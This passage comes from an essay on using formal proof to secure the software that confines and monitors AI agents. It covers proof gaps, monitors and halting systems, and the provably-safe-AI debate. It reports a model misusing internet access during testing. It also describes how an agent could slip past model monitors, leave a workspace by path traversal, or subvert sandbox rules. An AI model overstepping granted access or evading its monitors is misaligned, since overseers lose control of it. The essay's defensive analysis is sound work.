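Moon and Varshney tried the system on two agents, with and without the restriction. The restriction made little difference for the first agent. The second agent reads documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for files and tool calls. With the restriction, the model represented reading a document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools became a rule about approved documents. Without it, the model left the tool-call record empty because the agent made no tool calls. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and nothing limited which documents the agent could read.

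This empty result passed all the checks because they test other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each record in the specification can contain something. With only two agents and four runs, the experiment can't show how often the restriction helps.

### What the PocketFlow proof leaves out

The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified loop. If other Python code lets the agent open a network connection, the proof does not cover that connection. The proof also leaves out concurrency, timing, hardware faults and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. An agent could still lie to its user without breaking any of the three rules.

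The guarantee is more useful when the approved actions are narrow. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the loop can confirm that the agent called an approved tool, but the command could do almost anything.

Even the narrow rules need careful reading. The theorem requires each file's path to start with the workspace's path. If this is a plain comparison of text, it accepts `/work/../secrets`, where `..` means the folder above. The agent could then leave the workspace without breaking the rule, unless other code simplified such paths before the check.

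### Claude's formalization of its own toolkit

Random comparison links the proofs about Cedar to the running program, and compilation does the same for PocketFlow. The formalization of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit developers use to build agents, seems to have had no such link. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the SDK. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. The work produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on which part of a program runs first.

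Tolmach and Klaus, of Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating the exercise as evidence that the toolkit is now correct. Claude read the code and wrote its own interpretation of it in Lean. If that interpretation omits how the code handles some error, a proof about it can succeed even though the real code is wrong.

In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

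The theorem can be wrong, as can the model of the code. In another of their examples, a system had to formalize the false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the false claim became provable.

This criticism affects any claim that no bugs remain, but not the 16 fixes, since developers can check each one against the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into mathematics by fixed rules, or at least running the model and the program on the same random inputs, as the Cedar team does. The second method might work less well for the Agent SDK, because a race condition can depend on timing that random inputs do not control.

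### Rules about earlier actions, and the log they need

An agent's actions can each be acceptable but harmful in sequence. PocketFlow's rules would let an agent read a confidential file in its workspace and then send it out with an approved email tool. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes rules AWS now offers that take the agent's earlier actions into account. Such a rule could block email after the agent has read a confidential file.

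*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a policy can leave safety gaps even when the software enforces it correctly. Suppose an account must never go below zero and the policy permits payments of up to $100. From a balance of $150, two permitted payments of $100 leave the account at −$50. The paper proposes that every call come with a proof that it preserves the real requirement. A small checker verifies the proof, so even an untrusted agent can write it.

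Rules about the past depend on a reliable log. At a minimum, each new version of the log must consist of the whole old version followed by the new entries, so by induction no entry ever disappears. Moon and Varshney's specification for the document-reading agent includes a clause requiring new versions to extend the old log in this way.

That covers only what the logging program does. Someone with access to the disk could still edit the file. A common defence is to add to each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of everything before it and keep a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine. Deleting an entry then changes the fingerprints that follow. Entries added since the last copy remain exposed, so copies have to be made often.

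The log must also be complete. If a program records an action after carrying it out, a crash between the two steps leaves the action unrecorded. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that records each action before the tool runs. After a crash, the log may list an action that never happened, but the system will not repeat a payment whose outcome is unknown.

None of this shows that an entry is true. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about verifying AI development, mentions one way to check logs of a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor reruns the model on a sample of the logged inputs and compares the new outputs with the logged ones. Small rounding differences can make the outputs differ even when the log is accurate, although researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that deals with this.

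### When the monitor is itself a model

Some decisions are too subtle for fixed rules, so developers have another AI model review the agent's actions. For each action, this monitor can approve, refuse or fail to answer. The property to prove is

if action a runs, then the monitor approved a

If the monitor crashes or takes too long, it hasn't approved the action, so the action doesn't run. Each approval must also be for an exact action and valid only once, as *LEANGUARD* requires of user approvals. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $20 refund and use it to issue one for $2,000.

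Current tools can readily prove this property, because the proof can treat the monitor as Moon and Varshney treat the agent, as a method that may return anything. The proof then stays valid when developers replace the monitor with a newer model. But it doesn't establish that the monitor is any good, because it holds for every possible monitor, including one that approves everything.

*Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization system whose core, written in Lean, checks that an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs. The core does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly. This limit also applies to human reviewers, who may stop reading carefully after hundreds of requests.

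Proving that a monitor's judgement is right would require a theorem about its weights that nobody yet knows how to state. Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Developers can measure how often a monitor catches known attacks, but an agent trying to get past the monitor will look for the cases it misses, so the agent may succeed much more often than the test suggests.

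Developers can limit the damage by requiring each action to pass both the monitor and a fixed rule. If the rule allows at most 20 refunds a day of up to $500 each, an agent that completely fools the monitor can give away no more than $10,000 a day. Developers can prove that this limit holds whatever the monitor does.

### Halting within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that stops models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the server checks a job's authorization when the job next requests output from the model, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay arises because servers briefly store recent authorizations instead of checking every request with Control Room.

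As a specification, the limit might read:

if Control Room receives a stop order for job j at time t, no server produces output for j after t + 35 seconds

The time limit makes the claim testable, because a single word of output after 36 seconds is a violation. If the specification required only that the job stop eventually, no test could refute it, since the job might always stop later.

A proof could use the fact that authorizations expire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each one expires 30 seconds after Control Room issues it, and that no request to the model may run longer than 5 seconds.

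1. After time t, Control Room issues no new authorizations for the job.
2. Any authorization that a server still holds dates from before t, so it expires by t + 30.
3. A request that starts just before then ends by t + 35.

The argument does not depend on a message reaching the servers, because the authorizations expire even if Control Room crashes or the network fails. OpenAI says its system also stops the model's output if Control Room goes down.

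The proof would still rest on several assumptions. Every server that can run the model has to make the check, because a copy of the weights on a server without it would be unaffected. Clocks have to be accurate, because a server whose clock runs 10% slow would treat an authorization as valid for about 33 seconds instead of 30. Servers also have to cut off long requests on time, even when overloaded. The specification covers only job j, so it doesn't prevent someone from restarting the same work as a new job.

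The 35 seconds also begin with the order to stop, not with the behaviour that prompted it. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, the agent has ten minutes and 35 seconds. At ten actions a second, an agent can take 350 actions in 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate. Stopping the model's output does not stop programs the agent has already started, so the sandbox would need its own time limit for shutting them down.

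## How much of AI safety could rest on proof?

Proof can probably secure much of the software that confines and supervises AI systems, but nobody has shown how to prove that the systems' behaviour will be good for people. Some researchers have argued since 2023 that safety requires guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. Critics reply that proving such guarantees would require a mathematical model of the world, and that no such model exists. By 2026 the British programme set up to build these guarantees had turned mainly to securing software, which several of the critics also support.

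### Guarantees about an AI's effects

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control AI much more capable than people. Under their plan, powerful hardware would run a program only if it came with a machine-checked proof that it met agreed safety rules. Developers would train neural networks to discover good methods, then use other AI tools to turn those methods into ordinary code. Most deployed systems would use this code instead of neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" meant that the laws of physics would rule out harm.

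Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no approach other than proof will do. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A capable enough adversary may find that way.

If a program running on a precisely described machine is safe, it can in principle be proved safe, because someone could check every state the program can reach and would end up with either a proof or a violation. The inference from safe to provable is weaker for physical systems, because a model may omit the facts that make the system safe. For example, if a model of a locked room describes the lock but not the walls, nobody can prove from it that an intruder stays out, even if the walls are solid.

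The plan also relies on a proof checker that no AI can fool and that no AI wrote. In 2026, people using AI found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false theorems. Claude wrote one of the remedies, a verified kernel called con-leche.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. Each approach has three components, and a verified library has a modest version of all three:

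| Component | For an AI system | For a verified Java library |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the system's outputs change the world, and how uncertain this is | How Java's integers and memory behave |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | The contract |
| Verifier | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm | KeY |

Models, specifications and proof checkers have all failed for conventional software. Bentley's model of integers was wrong, TimSort's contract did not require the output to be sorted, and Lean's kernel had bugs. Those programs ran on machines that people had designed and documented, which are far easier to model than a city or a human body. But a better model of integers exposed the midpoint bug immediately, so errors in a model can be corrected.

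Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that fall short of certainty. They point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A system that runs for months would need an extraordinarily accurate model, and ε has to come from observation because the proof cannot supply it.

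### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the basic objection that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. When engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, it ruled out certain bugs but could not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since roughly half of all such missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

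Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and proving that a new virus is harmless would mean predicting its effects over years. The model would also need accurate starting data, and Google's researchers produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping only a millionth of a human brain.

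Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect proof. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether the proof matches the wiring of the actual machine, or whether the machine has hidden changes. A customer using an AI service over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all.

One of the comments on Dickson's essay shows that proving safety is difficult even when biology isn't involved. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory. But if the program may send ordinary requests to other computers, some sequence of harmless-looking requests could trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule that out, the proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact. Forbidding all contact would solve the problem, but it would make most programs useless.

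This distinction seems to me the most useful one in the debate, because it separates two similar-sounding claims about an AI agent. The first, that no packet leaves the sandbox, is a claim about the sandbox that a solver can check. The second, that no packet the agent sends does any harm, involves everyone who might receive one. When Claude Mythos 5 misused the internet access that British testers had given it, only a proof of the second claim would have helped.

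In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, and also doubts that verified code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks, which supports that doubt so far.

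Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe do not ask for proof either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers no, because a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle. It says disaster is the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, so there is no need to argue over small remaining risks.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That means no known method solves every case quickly. On its own this is not a strong objection, because Kani's solvers routinely handle SAT problems, which are also NP-complete.

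### How the proponents answer

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. Experience with conventional software supports this. Adding one comparison to TimSort made its stack provably large enough, and AWS planned its Nitro Isolation Engine around verification from the start. It is less clear how this approach could cover the people an AI talks to, since engineers don't design them.

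Omohundro also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life. Other commenters answered that nobody could use those laws to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure without experiments to guide the approximations.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to handle human behaviour without predicting it. The model can allow a person to take any action in a set, and the verifier must prove safety for every one. Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof treats the AI this way, which works because its rules concern only files, tools and steps. With people, the approach quickly becomes too strict. If a reader might do anything after receiving a message, no message can be proved harmless. Narrowing the set makes a proof possible, but then someone has to justify excluding the other reactions.

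They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Much of the benefit in the library cases came from making assumptions explicit. De Gouw and colleagues, for example, found TimSort's broken invariant by writing it down. A world model could therefore help find mistakes even if it never supported a guarantee.

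Part of the dispute arises because people are responding to different claims. Dickson attacks Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that AI would make only those biological designs that were provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues give a narrower example, a synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of them is an ordinary programming problem, though a new pathogen would not be on the list.

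The proponents were right that AI would become good at proving theorems. Omohundro expected it to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has since gone well beyond that and made proofs about software much easier to produce. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but expected modelling and specification to remain hard, which still looks right.

### What ARIA's programme became

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research agency. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees of safety in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a formal model and specification.

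ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway.

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 by its new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a related reason. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but they did. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. It is now providing £22 million for eight security projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code in Android devices.

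None of this shows that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. ARIA's stated reasons are about timing and politics, and the mathematical work continues. ARIA lists several theory projects on modelling systems that involve chance and one on verifying neural networks. Ammann hopes to move into fields such as energy and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in 2027, so it will probably not test the original idea on the scale its founders intended.

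### Securing the software around AI

ARIA's new priority is close to a position that people on both sides of the debate already held. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro described the goal as protecting infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, from attack by AI. Dickson thinks it is worth continuing to verify code in systems such as power plants. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work.

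ARIA's 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, argues that software can favour the defender. An attacker who can only send data to a program succeeds by driving it into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify the permitted states and prove that the program never leaves them, such an attacker cannot succeed. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides some practical evidence for this. In its tests, verified components including seL4 withstood attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter.

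Plans have become much more detailed since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro called it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. ARIA's call includes a project on SSH, the usual program for logging in to servers remotely. Even the minimum version covers how the server reads packets, sets up an encrypted connection, authenticates users and handles simultaneous events. A complete replacement for an SSH server is a stretch goal. Tegmark and Omohundro's one-sentence requirement was easy to write because it omitted these details.

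ARIA's argument also excludes deception of staff, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The excluded routes matter a great deal for AI, since wrong network settings caused several of the containment failures of 2026. Another commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and said the eventual solution would require all AIs to run on proven infrastructure.

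### From libraries to AI infrastructure

Successful proofs about library code are only partial evidence that the same methods will work on AI infrastructure. Unlike a sorting routine, the software around an AI agent may have no short specification, no stable interface and no callers who want it to work.

| | Library function | AI infrastructure | Effect on the case for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Short, and often agreed | Long, and partly a matter of policy | Weaker |
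| Interface | Stable for years | Changes with new tools and permissions | Weaker |
| Execution | Often one thread | Many machines, with time limits | Weaker |
| Rare inputs | Seldom occur | An adversary looks for them | Stronger |
| One serious failure | Usually a crash or wrong answer | Possibly an escape | Stronger |
| Design | Existing programs depend on it | Often still open to change | Stronger |

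Writing the specification is probably the largest obstacle. Everyone agrees what "sorted" means, but each company has to decide which files an agent may read, and may later change those rules. Developers can reduce the problem by proving a small, stable core correct and storing the policy separately as data. AWS's proof that Cedar denies any request no policy permits stays valid when administrators change the policies, though each new policy still needs its own review.

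An agent trying to escape will violate a contract's preconditions whenever doing so helps it. Software that receives data from an agent must therefore either accept every possible input or check the preconditions itself. Java's IdentityHashMap, for example, neither accepted every possible input nor checked its precondition when it loaded saved maps.

Rare bugs are also worth finding when an adversary might exploit them. Suppose one request in a trillion gets past a permission check. At a million ordinary requests a day, that would happen by chance about once in 2,700 years, and most library maintainers would reasonably ignore the bug. An agent that can read the code may find that request in an afternoon. Oracle treated the LinkedList overflow as an ordinary bug partly because an attacker would need billions of operations to trigger it, but a program running in a sandbox may have days to perform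 them.

Proof may also uncover worse mistakes in AI infrastructure than it did in Java's library, because AI infrastructure is often newer. Claude found more than 100 soundness bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which suggests that even established security code can be in poor condition.

The adversary may also have helped write the software. AI systems now write code, specifications and proofs, so a specification could be weak on purpose, which nobody suspected of Java's developers. A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but the specification still needs review.

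### A proof inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence supports each one. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide safety cases with quantified guarantees, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced that rate to under 0.4%. That history supports demanding evidence from developers, but engineers made bridges safer without proving that they would never collapse.

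Suppose a developer claims that an agent cannot send data to the internet during a test. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The hypervisor confines the agent to its virtual machine | Proof |
| The network rules permit no route to the internet | Solver check |
| The machines run that hypervisor with those rules | Signed records of what each machine loaded, and checks of live settings |
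| The hardware behaves as the proof assumes | Hardware tests |
| No other connection exists | Inspection and attempted attacks |
| Blocking the internet prevents the harm in question | Human analysis of the threats |

The third row is Dickson's question about the synthesizer on the bench. Ammann also raises it, noting that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the actual system. Signed records can provide that reason much more easily for software on known machines than for a device with unknown wiring. The problem in the last row has no technical answer. An agent with no internet access could still put harmful code in the work it hands over.

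The proof in the first row can't make up for a weakness in another row, but it narrows the remaining work. Testers no longer have to search the hypervisor's code for mistakes the proof rules out, and can attack the proof's assumptions instead.

ARIA has built its security projects around this division of labour. In its call, it warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and trusted components may fail in use. Under the plan, teams build and verify for six weeks, and then an independent group, which can watch the whole development process, spends a week trying to break the result. ARIA also judges each team on how clearly it states what its proof covers and assumes, because the rest of a safety case depends on that information.

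Proof can also support claims about how safeguards combine. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. An agent looking for weaknesses can destroy that independence. It might persuade a model-based monitor to approve a change to the sandbox's network rules, defeating both safeguards at once. Developers can prove that the monitor's approval cannot change those rules. They would still have to measure how often the monitor fails, but fooling it would no longer open the sandbox in this way.
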